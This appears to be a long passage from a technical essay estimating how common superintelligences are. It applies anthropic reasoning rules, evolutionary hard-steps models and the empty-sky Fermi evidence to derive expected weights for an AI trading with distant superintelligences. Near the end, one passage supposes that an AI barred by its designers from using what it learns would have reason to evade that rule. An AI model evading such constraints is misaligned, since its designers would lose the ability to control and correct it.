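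The most useful cases are abilities related to intelligence that evolved outside our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also use tools. The path from the first nervous systems to this level of intelligence therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

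Mills and colleagues report that the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who proposed ten candidate hard steps in 1986, looked for steps that had happened only once and were essential for an intelligent species. An ability that evolved several times does not meet the first condition.

Shulman and Bostrom also use the timing of evolution. In the hard-steps model, hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart, so it is very unlikely that more than one happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

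The evidence has large gaps:

- Nervous systems evolved only once, as far as we know, so they could have been arbitrarily improbable.
- The common ancestor of humans and octopuses may have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible in both lines.
- The brains of octopuses or crows may work in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence.
- No other species has reached our level, though humans may have prevented this by taking over the world first.

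None of this evidence concerns the origin of life, where the uncertainty about λ is greatest. Under SSA, it can raise the estimate of f_int by ruling out some of the ways intelligence could be rare, but it doesn't change the probability that life originates only once per 10^200 Hubble volumes.

Shulman and Bostrom find strong support for easy evolution under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. They conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument about engineers, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats that conclusion. The conclusion applies only partly to λ, because engineers can start with working computers, while evolution had to start with chemistry.

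### Using a rule consistently

Each rule requires different information before an estimator can apply it to λ.

| Rule | What the estimator must specify | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | The reference class, and the size of the universe | Repeat the calculation with a wider and a narrower class |
| SIA | What counts as our evidence, and how many observers have it on each hypothesis | Change only f_super and see that the odds stay the same |
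| ADT | Whether to add up or average value, and whose decisions are linked to ours | Ask which plan we would choose before knowing where we would live |
| FNC | The chance that someone has exactly our memories | See that this chance is far below 1 on every hypothesis |

The most common mistake is to change the reference class partway through the estimate. For example, an estimator might count only civilisations at our stage when deciding what our existence shows, which leaves the odds on λ even, but then count every individual in the universe when arguing that civilisations rarely grow large. Using the wider class for the first question as well may change the odds on λ.

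An estimator may also count our existence twice. If the prior already gives common life a high probability because life arose on Earth, multiplying by the number of observers counts that fact again. Kipping's odds from the timing evidence avoid this problem because they compare the dates that observers would find, given that they exist. The estimator can then apply SIA to account for the number of observers.

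A third sign of trouble is counting the wrong agents. Under SIA, a hypothesis doesn't become more probable by containing more superintelligences, members of galactic civilisations or people who see a sky full of aliens, because all of these agents know they are not in our position.

SIA also applies to the size of the universe. At a given density, a universe with twice as many Hubble volumes contains twice as many people like us, so SIA makes it twice as probable. Anyone who uses SIA to argue for a high λ but ignores its effect on size needs a reason to treat the two differently, such as Neal's view that the argument from companions works for density but not for size.

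## Adding the evidence of an empty sky

SIA multiplies the probability of each density by the number of civilisations like ours, so on its own it would push the estimate of λ as high as the prior allows. The Fermi observation, that we see no alien civilisation and none has reached our galaxy, lowers the estimate because it counts against hypotheses on which many expanding civilisations arose in our past. An expanding civilisation spreads between galaxies and visibly changes what it occupies, so if such civilisations were common, one would probably have occupied the Milky Way before humans evolved.

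### Why radio silence is weak evidence

Astronomers have listened for alien radio signals for decades without a confirmed detection. Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, used a simple model of the Milky Way as a flat disc to calculate how surprising this is. We can pick up a civilisation's signals only while they are passing the Earth. If one new transmitting civilisation appears in the galaxy every year and each transmits for about 630 years, there is about a 99 per cent chance that we would have detected at least one.

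If one civilisation appears every million years instead, the same formula gives a chance of about five in a million. Yet at that rate the galaxy would produce 10,000 civilisations in ten billion years, and a Hubble volume would produce about 10^14. The model also counts every passing signal as detected, although real searches cover only part of the sky and miss faint signals. Radio silence is therefore compatible with enormous densities of civilisations. Expanding civilisations are much harder to miss, because they would eventually arrive here.

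### Travel between galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), examined designs for self-replicating probes, machines that travel to another galaxy and build copies of themselves from the material there. They concluded that launching such probes to a vast number of galaxies would take only a tiny share of one galaxy's energy and materials. According to Olson (2020), *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, the main difference between travelling to another star and to another galaxy is the time it takes. A civilisation need only build the first probes, since these make all the later ones.

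The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe that starts at 80 per cent of the speed of light would slow to 56 per cent after ten billion years. It could avoid most of this loss by stopping at a galaxy every few hundred million years to gather energy and accelerate again. Because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, civilisations that start early can go further. One that set out five billion years ago could reach 2.7 times the volume we could reach by leaving now.

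The number of civilisations that could have arrived already depends on when suitable planets formed. Star formation peaked a few billion years after the Big Bang. The formation of Earth-like planets may have lagged by about two billion years, because they need heavy elements made by earlier stars. Suppose that a civilisation, where one arises, appears about 4.55 billion years after its planet forms, as ours did, with a standard deviation of a billion years. Suppose also that its probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and accelerate again every 300 million years.

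For each moment in the past, we take the number of planets per unit volume on which a civilisation could have appeared at that moment and multiply it by the volume from which its probes could have reached us by now. Adding these products over the history of the universe gives N, the number of planets from which an expanding civilisation could have reached the Milky Way. On these assumptions, N is about 1.74 × 10^16.

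### The chance of finding the galaxy empty

Let f be the chance that a suitable planet produces an expanding civilisation. It is the product of f_life, f_int and the fraction of intelligent species that go on to expand. Each of the N planets has a chance of 1 − f of not producing such a civilisation, so the chance that none of them did is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−Nf)

The table shows this chance for several values of f. It also shows the relative number of civilisations at our stage, which is proportional to f if we hold the fraction that expand fixed. Multiplying the two gives the relative weight of each value under SIA, if all the values were equally probable beforehand.

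| f | Expected number that could have reached us (Nf) | Chance that none did | Relative number of civilisations at our stage | Relative weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−20 | 0.0002 | 99.98% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10^−18 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10^−17 | 0.2 | 84% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10^−16 | 1.7 | 18% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10^−15 | 17 | 3 × 10^−8 | 100 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| 10^−14 | 174 | 3 × 10^−76 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^−73 |

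The empty galaxy practically rules out values of f above 10^−15 but is no evidence against very low ones. Suppose the prior is log-uniform from 10^−200 to 1 and we use SSA with a reference class that does not favour any density over another. Observing an empty galaxy then eliminates only about 8 per cent of the prior probability, and there is a 98 per cent chance that f is below 10^−20. Under SIA, low values also lose almost all their weight, because they imply so few civilisations like ours.

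### Deriving the estimate by hand

With a log-uniform prior, the probability density of f is proportional to 1/f. SIA multiplies this by f, which cancels the prior and leaves a constant. The Fermi observation then multiplies it by e^(−Nf). After rescaling so that the total is 1, the result is

P(f) = N e^(−Nf)

This is an exponential distribution with a median of ln 2/N = 0.693/(1.74 × 10^16), or about 4.0 × 10^−17. 90 per cent of the probability lies between 3 × 10^−18 and 1.7 × 10^−16, a range of less than two orders of magnitude, compared with 200 for the prior.

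A computer simulation with a more detailed prior gives a median of 3.9 × 10^−17. In that prior, life typically starts on only one planet in 10^100, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If life instead typically starts about once per planet, with the same spread, the median rises only to 4.0 × 10^−17. The result requires only that the prior give some probability to values of f between about 10^−20 and 10^−15 and vary little within that range.

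Olson derived the same distribution for the rate at which expanding civilisations appear. He notes that the limits of the prior don't affect the result, even for a prior as wide as the astronomer Brian Lacki's, which covers 10^122 orders of magnitude. He sees this as an advantage but also a reason for suspicion, because an assumption that overrides nearly everything else we might believe about the rate is very strong. He considers that assumption, SIA, the weakest part of his argument.

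### From planets to Hubble volumes

The number of expanding civilisations is f times the number of suitable planets. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses an estimate of 10^19 rocky planets around Sun-like stars in the observable universe. Multiplying this by the median of f gives about 400 expanding civilisations per observable universe, or 12 per Hubble volume. But this calculation uses two different planet counts, since the figure for N implies roughly 10^20 suitable planets in the observable universe. If the same count were used throughout, the number of civilisations wouldn't depend on it, because ten times fewer planets would make N ten times smaller and the estimate of f ten times larger.

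Olson's method avoids the problem because it doesn't count planets. He uses α, the number of expanding civilisations that appear per billion years in a cube with sides of a billion light-years, at the time when they appear most often. If they expand at a speed v, which he expresses as a fraction of the speed of light, the chance that our region is still empty is

e^(−αv³s)

where s is about 1,268 in matching units. It adds up the regions from which light could have reached us, giving less weight to times when fewer civilisations appeared. The factor v³ is there because a civilisation travelling at half the speed of light covers an eighth of the volume that its light does.

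The median of α under SIA is ln 2/(v³s). The table converts this to totals by assuming that civilisations appear at close to the peak rate for ten billion years. The last column gives the chance that we could see at least one expanding civilisation from Earth, which under SIA is 1 − v³.

| Speed, as a fraction of the speed of light | Per observable universe | Per Hubble volume | Chance that at least one is visible |
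|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 68,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 18,000 | 550 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 4,500 | 130 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3,100 | 90 | 27% |

Civilisations that expand more slowly can be more common because they leave more space empty for longer. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, the estimate is about 130 per Hubble volume, compared with an upper limit of 10^20 superintelligences in some of the earlier priors on λ. The assumed ten billion years could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that matters little here.

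### Looking for occupied galaxies

A civilisation could be visible from Earth before it arrives here. If it is a billion light-years away and expands at 80 per cent of the speed of light, its light arrives about 250 million years before its probes, ignoring the expansion of space. Astronomers can look for waste heat, the infrared radiation that a civilisation would give off after using the energy of its stars. Griffith and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies and, as the Center on Long-Term Risk reports, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

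This result is weaker evidence than the number of galaxies suggests. The observable universe contains about four million times as many galaxies as the survey covered, and the survey would have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight. Searching nearby galaxies also adds little to what we know from the fact that nobody has arrived. A hundred thousand galaxies at average density would fill a sphere about 300 million light-years in radius. If we could see an occupied galaxy in that sphere, probes expanding from it at 80 per cent of the speed of light would reach us within about 75 million years. The survey could therefore detect only civilisations that would arrive soon by cosmic standards. A search of much more distant galaxies would provide more information.

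Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out what such a search would show about speed. SIA divides the prior probability of each speed by v³, since slow expansion leaves room for more civilisations like ours. Someone who thought that the practical limit was equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light should, under SIA, be 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed. If slow civilisations were that common, however, we should be able to see many of them. After a search that finds nothing, the divisor becomes

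v³ + d(1 − v³)

where d is the fraction of visible expanding civilisations that the search would have detected. If d is a tenth, the probability of the lower speed falls to 88 per cent. If d is 1, it returns to 50 per cent, as though nobody had used SIA. Olson and Ord leave open what value of d would be right for existing observations.

They suggest that progress in spaceflight could test SIA sooner than a search of the sky. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to a nearby star, aims for 20 per cent of the speed of light. SIA predicts that engineers will run into unexpected difficulties at around that speed. If much faster craft proved practical, SIA or the assumptions about expansion would be wrong.

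Under SIA, a complete search that found nothing would lower the estimated density more if civilisations expand slowly. In Olson's model, the median would fall to about 70 expanding civilisations per Hubble volume, whatever their speed. That is about half the earlier median of 130 for civilisations expanding at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and about a thousandth of the earlier 68,000 for those expanding at 10 per cent. Even at this lower density, civilisations expanding at 80 per cent of the speed of light would eventually occupy about 99 per cent of the universe.

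### Humanity's early date

A different argument for expanding civilisations uses SSA. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues start from the hard-steps model, in which most civilisations appear late in the life of their planet. If planets around long-lived red dwarfs are habitable, nearly all civilisations should arise long after ours, and our arrival 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang would be surprisingly early.

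Hanson and colleagues propose that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones. We would then have appeared at a typical time for a civilisation that has not begun to expand, which is the reference class they implicitly use. They estimate that a civilisation from Earth would meet another in about 200 million to two billion years, and that each would control between 10^5 and 10^7 galaxies. If such civilisations eventually occupied every galaxy, there would be about 1,100 to 110,000 per Hubble volume.

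The Center on Long-Term Risk built a similar model and reached the opposite conclusion under SSA. Its model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, the fraction of civilisations that expand and how fast they expand. It compares how well each combination of values fits when we appeared, the age and remaining life of our planet, and the absence of visible expanding civilisations. The table shows the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, under priors that make intelligent life more or less common.

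| Rule | Optimistic prior | Balanced prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| ADT, adding up value | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, averaging value | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

For ADT, the percentages are the shares of decision weight these cases should get. Under SSA, the balanced prior also gives about an 85 per cent chance that no expanding civilisation will ever appear in our future light cone, the part of space and time we could still affect. Under SIA, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers it almost certain that many will appear there.

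The disagreement with Hanson and colleagues is mainly about long-lived stars. Under SSA, our early date can be explained in two ways: expanding civilisations will soon end the period in which new ones can arise, or planets around long-lived stars are rarely habitable. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the second explanation a substantial prior probability, so it is favoured under SSA, and expanding civilisations aren't needed to explain our date. When its model requires that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and uses broad uniform priors for the rest, the probability that we are alone falls to 59 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent if we also drop the assumption that no civilisation is visible and assume only that none has reached us. Finding out whether planets around red dwarfs can support complex life would therefore change the SSA estimate a great deal.

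The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that Hanson and colleagues change their reference class partway through. To estimate that there were several hard steps, they compare the Earth with planets that stay habitable for about five billion years. Among civilisations on such planets, we are not very early, because star formation is declining and nearly all of them will have appeared within about 50 billion years. To conclude that we are early, Hanson and colleagues then compare us with civilisations on all planets. But if they had compared the Earth with all planets from the start, its short habitable lifetime would have been evidence that there are few hard steps or few habitable planets around long-lived stars.

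One of Hanson's co-authors has defended the method by asking how accurate civilisations' predictions would be. Suppose each civilisation guesses the distance to its nearest expanding neighbour, and they later meet and compare guesses. If each had treated itself as a random member of that group, the guesses would be good on average. This is a reason to count each civilisation once, however many people it has. However, the meeting can happen only if expanding civilisations exist, so accurate guesses don't show how probable such civilisations are.

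Hanson's argument also requires us to forget our date while still knowing a great deal about stars and planets, and it is hard to say what prior someone in that position should have. The doomsday argument has the same difficulty. If the reference class also includes the members of expanding civilisations, Olum's argument applies and our early date counts against such civilisations.

### Two illustrative worlds

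The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two example worlds. In both, planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. The one that best fits our observations is the world mentioned earlier, with about 7,000 expanding civilisations per observable universe. They already occupy 22 per cent of space, and their light has reached 35 per cent. Only one in 40 civilisations like ours expands. If none is visible from Earth yet, the first will probably become visible in about 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in twenty million. A civilisation from Earth would end up with about 0.1 per cent of the volume it could otherwise affect, which would still include at least 100,000 galaxies.

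Someone who uses ADT and adds up value might act as if they lived in the other world, which has only about 150 expanding civilisations per observable universe, or between four and five per Hubble volume. In this world, nine in ten civilisations like ours expand, and an expanding civilisation from Earth would reach almost a third of its future light cone. There are fewer copies of us, but each has far more influence. Averaged over all the worlds in the model, this way of deciding gives most weight to cases with about 40 expanding civilisations per affectable universe, or 27 per Hubble volume.

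### How the estimates compare

The estimates differ more in their rule of reasoning than in their model of expansion.

| Estimate | Prior | Rule | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand | Log-uniform chance per planet | SIA | None has reached us | 4 × 10^−17 per planet |
| Olson | Log-uniform rate of appearance | SIA | None has reached us | About 130 per Hubble volume at 80% of the speed of light |
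| Olson and Ord | Log-uniform rate for civilisations at our stage | SIA | None has reached us or, in a second version, none is visible | Slower travel and fewer civilisations that expand |
| Hanson and colleagues | Several hard steps and long-lived planets | SSA | Our early date | About 1,100 to 110,000 per Hubble volume |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Eight uncertain quantities | SIA | Our date and planet, and none visible | Almost certainly many |
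| Center on Long-Term Risk | The same | SSA | The same | About 85% chance of none in our future light cone |

The priors differ widely before SIA is applied. When they are converted to expanding civilisations per observable universe, the prior by Sandberg and colleagues is relatively optimistic, the Center on Long-Term Risk's balanced prior is in the middle, and the simulation's prior, with life starting on one planet in 10^100, is the most pessimistic. These differences almost disappear under SIA but remain under SSA, because an empty sky provides so little evidence about low densities.

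### Superintelligences that leave the sky empty

All these figures count expanding civilisations, whereas λ counts superintelligences. The limit does not apply to a superintelligence that stays in its own planetary system or spreads without changing anything we could see.

Suppose that C civilisations at our stage arise per Hubble volume, a fraction B of them build a superintelligence, and a fraction E of those superintelligences expand. The empty sky limits the product C × B × E, which has a median of about 130 under SIA if the expanding superintelligences travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. The density of superintelligences, λ, is C × B, so at that median it equals 130/E. This makes λ 260 if half of them expand and 130 million if only one in a million does, and we would see the same empty sky in both cases.

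SIA favours the second case because, for a fixed number of expanding civilisations, there can be more civilisations like ours if a smaller share of them expand. Olson and Ord show that SIA divides the prior probability of each value of E, the chance of expanding, by that value. If values of one half and one in a million were equally likely beforehand, SIA would favour the smaller one by 500,000 to 1. Katja Grace used similar reasoning in her earlier post *SIA Doomsday* (2010). She argued that, under SIA, the galaxy is probably full of civilisations at our stage, and since none has visibly gone further, something probably stops nearly all of them. Such an obstacle is called a late filter because it lies ahead of us.

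Besides extinction, the filter could be that civilisations fail to build superintelligence, or that their superintelligences choose to stay at home. Olson and Ord found that SIA makes every independent obstacle more probable in the same way, so we can't use it to identify which one is at work, though the difference is important for λ. A low E means that there are many superintelligences for each one that expands. A low B doesn't reduce λ as long as C can rise to compensate, but C can't exceed the number of suitable planets. If superintelligence is impossible, λ is zero however many civilisations there are.

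The earlier rule that SIA leaves the odds on f_super unchanged holds only if superintelligences don't affect how many civilisations like ours arise. If they expand and occupy planets where other civilisations might have evolved, SIA counts against high values of f_super too.

Suppose we give a prior probability of 1 per cent to the most extreme case, in which expansion is impossible, and use a log-uniform prior on C that extends up to the 3 × 10^19 suitable planets in a Hubble volume. Under SIA, this hypothesis gains a factor of about 10^17 over one on which every civilisation expands, so we should be practically certain of it. An estimate of about 130 per Hubble volume therefore depends on assuming that a reasonable fraction of civilisations can expand, as the simulation did by setting the fraction between one in 10,000 and 1. Under SSA with even odds on density and a prior on f extending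 down to 10^−200, a 10 per cent probability that expansion is impossible would rise only to about 11 per cent.

Someone who uses ADT and adds up value has a reason to discount such cases. If expansion is a million times less likely, there can be a million times as many civilisations in our position, but each is a million times less likely to influence anything beyond its own planetary system. The two factors roughly cancel, so late filters keep about their prior weight. This reasoning applies to decisions about the distant future and doesn't show how many superintelligences exist but never expand.

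We might also be wrong about the sky, because advanced civilisations could be hiding from us or we could be living in a computer simulation whose makers left the sky empty. The Center on Long-Term Risk tested several ways in which expanding civilisations might simulate civilisations like ours. In most cases the conclusions barely changed. SIA still favoured many expanding civilisations, while SSA with all observers in the reference class did not.

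### Whether superintelligences would expand

Since so much depends on the prior probability of expansion, the arguments for expansion need to be strong. Olson's main argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Expansion also requires only one group to launch one self-replicating craft, so a civilisation stays at home only if everyone in it keeps refraining. Even if most civilisations stay at home, the few that expand will eventually occupy most of the space.

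However, nobody has yet shown that travel between stars, let alone galaxies, is practical. Every civilisation might destroy itself first, or exhaust its resources if it keeps growing. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that only peaceful civilisations would survive the invention of weapons capable of destroying them, and that these would be the least likely to conquer a galaxy. Such obstacles would keep the universe empty only if they stopped almost every civilisation. If one in a thousand overcame them, the limit on civilisations like ours would be only a thousand times higher.

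The model of Hanson and colleagues assumes that some civilisations expand quickly, last for billions of years, change their surroundings visibly and prevent new civilisations from arising, and that the births of these civilisations follow the hard-steps formula. If these five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 33 per cent. That is large enough to matter in an estimate of λ, but it would leave about 67 per cent for other possibilities.

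Expansion might also be hard to see. Probes could use nuclear fuel from planets instead of surrounding stars with energy collectors, which would take time to build and might slow the probes down. A civilisation that expected to meet others might avoid attention, or might leave its territory attractive enough to share. Olson doubts many would expand in such hard-to-see ways, because using more energy gives a civilisation an advantage and collecting starlight doesn't seem especially difficult.

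If quiet civilisations also allowed new life to evolve in the galaxies they occupied, even our existence in an apparently empty galaxy would be little evidence against them. The factor e^(−Nf) applies only to civilisations that would have prevented us from arising or that we would have noticed. An estimate of λ needs a separate prior for the others, and the empty sky sets almost no upper limit on how common they are.

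## Turning an uncertain density into an expected weight

Our own existence and the empty sky narrow the range of λ, but they do not reduce it to one number. An agent that has to decide how much distant superintelligences should count must therefore average over the densities that remain possible. The expected weight is

E[W] = Σ P(λ) × W(λ)

We calculate the expected weight by multiplying the weight at each density λ by the probability of that density and adding up the results. When λ is uncertain by hundreds of orders of magnitude, calculating the weight only at a best guess for λ can give an answer that is wrong by nearly as many orders of magnitude.

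### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose λ is log-uniform between 10^−200 and 10^10. These limits make the arithmetic easy and are not an estimate. Suppose also that the aggregated term is the fraction of Hubble volumes with at least one maker of the token, so that W(λ) = 1 − e^(−λ).

The range covers 210 orders of magnitude, and its median is 10^−95. In the 10 orders above λ = 1, the weight is almost 1. In the 200 orders below, it is almost 0. The expected weight is therefore close to 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. For the exact figure, we use the probability density of λ, which is 1/(λ × 210 ln 10):

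E[W] = ∫ (1 − e^(−λ)) dλ / (λ × 210 ln 10) = (10 ln 10 + 0.577) / (210 ln 10) = 23.6/483.5 = 4.9%

The 0.577 is Euler's constant, and it appears because the weight rises gradually around λ = 1 instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

At the median density the weight is only 10^−95, so someone who took the median as a best guess would ignore distant superintelligences. The mean density is about 2 × 10^7, where the weight is practically 1, so someone who used it would treat them as present in every volume. An AI with 10^11 galaxies might consider the tokens a tenth as important as its main goal (γ = 0.1). If it had to choose without knowing λ, it would give up at most about 490 million galaxies for the tokens, compared with at most 10^−85 of a galaxy if it assumed the median density.

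Sandberg and colleagues found the same mistake in published work on the Drake equation, where 64 per cent of the estimates for our galaxy were above 100 civilisations. Treating any of these estimates as certain implies that an empty galaxy is practically impossible. The usual sign of this error is a single figure without a range.

The example so far ignores the evidence. As a crude stand-in for the empty sky, we can rule out every λ above 10 and leave the rest of the prior as it was. Only one order of magnitude above λ = 1 then remains, out of 201:

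E[W] = (ln 10 + 0.577) / (201 ln 10) = 2.88/462.8 = 0.6%

Under SIA, the number of civilisations like ours, which we can take to be proportional to λ, again cancels the 1/λ in the prior. Every value of λ between 0 and 10 becomes equally probable, and the expected weight is the plain average of W over that range:

E[W] = 1 − (1 − e^(−10))/10 = 90%

The choice between reasoning rules therefore changes the result by a factor of about 145. The exact cap matters much less. If we move it to 130, close to Olson's median for civilisations that expand at 80 per cent of the speed of light, the two figures become 1.2 and 99 per cent.

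### Sensitivity to the limits of the prior

Nobody knows where the prior should end, so the calculation is worth repeating with other limits. The table's last column gives the mean number of superintelligences per Hubble volume. This would be the expected weight if the term counted makers per volume with no maximum.

| Distribution of λ | Expected fraction of volumes | Mean number per volume |
|---|---|---|
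| Log-uniform from 10^−200 to 10^10 | 4.9% | 2 × 10^7 |
| Log-uniform from 10^−2000 to 10^10 | 0.5% | 2 × 10^6 |
| Log-uniform from 10^−200 to 10^20 | 9.2% | 2 × 10^17 |
| Half log-uniform from 10^−200 to 1, half from 1 to 10^10 | 50% | 2 × 10^8 |
| Log-uniform from 10^−200 to 10 | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| The same, with SIA | 90% | 5 |

Extending the prior downwards by 1,800 orders of magnitude reduces the expected fraction only about tenfold, because the result depends on the share of the prior's orders of magnitude that lies above λ = 1. Under SIA, the lower limit makes no difference.

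For a prior this wide, the expected fraction is nearly equal to the probability that λ is above about one half. This gives a quick estimate for other priors. Sandberg and colleagues' prior puts about 63 per cent of its probability above λ = 1, so its expected fraction is also roughly 63 per cent.

Raising the prior's upper limit from 10^10 to 10^20 almost doubles the expected fraction, but it multiplies the mean number by about ten billion. In the first row, 90 per cent of the mean comes from densities between 10^9 and 10^10, which have a probability of only 1 in 210. An estimate based on the total count therefore depends mostly on the prior's upper limit.

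If the term is the share of superintelligences that make the token, the result also depends on the size of the universe. In a closed universe of 150,000 Hubble volumes, existence becomes likely about 5.2 orders of magnitude below λ = 1. With the first prior, the expected weight is then (10 + 5.2 + 0.25)/210, or about 7.3 per cent. In a universe of 10^203 Hubble volumes, the expected weight is almost 100 per cent.

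### Before and after the agent learns λ

The expected weight of 4.9 per cent is based on what a designer knows. A superintelligence might later work out how life begins and so learn λ to within a few orders of magnitude. The weight it calculated would then be close to 0 or 1, and hardly ever near 4.9 per cent.

Suppose the AI from the example learns λ before it trades. At low densities it would give up at most about 10^10 × λ galaxies. Under the first prior, there is a 90 per cent chance that this is less than one galaxy and a 58 per cent chance that it is less than one atom. There is about a 5 per cent chance that λ is above 1, in which case the AI would give up between 6 and 9 per cent of its galaxies.

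Bostrom's worry about lost incentives applies to an uncertain density because the designer wants an incentive that works in whatever universe the AI finds itself. An average of 4.9 per cent looks sufficient even though it combines a strong incentive in a few cases with practically none in the rest.

Committing the AI to a plan before it learns λ, as Armstrong's theory allows, doesn't solve this, because the AI would choose the plan that scores best by its own utility function. Giving up galaxies in an almost empty universe would add almost no tokens, so the best plan gives up almost nothing in that case. Designers could forbid the AI from using what it learns, but it would then be wasting resources by its own standards and would have a reason to evade the rule.

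Raising γ also fails, because no fixed γ suits a weight that varies by 200 orders of magnitude. With γ at 10^199, the AI would give up 9 per cent of its resources at a λ of 10^−200, as intended. But at a λ of 10^−190 it would give up all but about a billionth of them. The designer therefore has to choose a term whose weight varies less.

### Counting copies twice

SIA and ADT are two ways of accounting for the number of agents like us, and an estimate should use only one of them. In the example with the cap at 10, someone who uses ADT and adds up everyone's gains keeps the original probabilities but multiplies the stakes at each density by λ. This gives the same 90 per cent as SIA. Someone who uses ADT but averages the gains stays at 0.6 per cent.

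Applying both adjustments counts the copies twice, as Sleeping Beauty's coupon, which pays £1 on tails, shows. If she cares about the total gain, uses SIA and also counts both of the purchases that follow tails, always buying at a price of x pounds appears to be worth

⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x = 4/3 − 5x/3

so she would pay up to 80 pence. Judged on Sunday, however, the plan is worth adopting only below 67 pence. If the price is 75 pence, she will buy, and lose 12.5 pence on average each time the experiment is run.

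In an estimate of λ, this error squares the effect of the number of agents. In the earlier example, there are a trillion times as many civilisations like ours under Common as under Rare. Suppose biologists found evidence that favoured Rare by 10^15 to 1. If we counted copies once, Rare would still be ahead by a thousand to one, but if we counted them twice, Common would be ahead by a billion to one.

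The error is hard to spot from the final weight alone. With the cap at 10, counting twice gives 98 per cent instead of 90, which looks just as reasonable. The better test, which Beauty failed, is whether the agent would have chosen this plan before it knew where it would find itself.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes the diagnosis and defends using SIA or SSA together with evidential decision theory, which takes linked choices into account. A person might find SIA convincing on questions that involve no decision, and evidential decision theory convincing on decisions that don't involve their own existence. Someone who keeps both could say that probabilities should follow the evidence, whatever bets they lead to. But we calculate a weight only to guide bets, so a rule that predictably loses by the agent's own standards is a poor choice.

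### Influence that shrinks as numbers grow

The calculation also assumes that our AI controls the same resources at every density. If superintelligences are common and expand, they divide the available space, so our AI has less to offer in the universes where it would find trading partners.

Suppose every superintelligence expands at the same time and they divide the affectable universe equally. That region is about 1.5 Hubble volumes, so it contains 1.5λ others on average, and our AI's average share is

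G(λ) = (1 − e^(−1.5λ))/(1.5λ)

This is almost 1 when superintelligences are rare, and about 0.7 per cent when λ is 100. If success at the main goal is proportional to resources, the relevant weight is the average of G × W divided by the average of G. With the first prior, that is 0.0023/0.952, or 0.24 per cent, about a twentieth of the original 4.9 per cent. The weight is lower because the AI can't have both 10^11 galaxies and 100 potential partners in every Hubble volume.

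The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this correction in its model of expanding civilisations. For someone who adds up value, the model multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of copies of us that go on to expand and by the average volume each would control. For someone who averages value, it also divides by the volume that all expanding civilisations control. Crowded worlds matter less to someone who adds up value if civilisations are likely to fight over the whole region, because most would lose everything. They matter more to someone who averages value if civilisations can trade on very good terms, because ours could then also influence what others do with their resources.

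An estimate that makes this mistake usually uses a fixed number of galaxies per agent but a variable number of agents. Multiplying the two gives more galaxies than the region contains.

### Values that vary with density

Estimates often multiply the expected number of superintelligences by an average probability that they have values we can work with. This is correct only if the values don't depend on the density. Suppose two densities are equally likely. At a λ of 100, one superintelligence in a hundred has suitable values, and at a λ of 0.01, 99 in a hundred do. The average density is about 50 and the average share is 50 per cent, which suggests 25 suitable agents per Hubble volume. The actual average is

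½ × (100 × 0.01) + ½ × (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.505

so the shortcut is too high by a factor of about 50.

There are plausible reasons for such a connection. If Sagan and Newman were right that only peaceful civilisations survive the invention of powerful weapons, this obstacle would make superintelligences both rarer and more peaceful. Crowding could also favour those that value expansion for its own sake, since others would lose territory to them. If intelligence is rare because it requires a long series of unusual conditions, the few species that achieve it may be more alike than the many species in a universe where it evolves easily. These are guesses, and the effects could cancel out. Someone with no view can still put the share of suitable agents inside the average, as a function of λ, and see whether a moderate connection changes the decision.

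### Small probabilities of enormous totals

A term without a maximum is exposed to a problem called Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal values each extra day equally, so he hands over the wallet, giving up one day for an expected 100.

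The mugger can always promise more, and Pascal's utility function puts no limit on how much those promises can be worth. Ruling out liars doesn't remove the problem. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging that relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic probabilities of affecting it.

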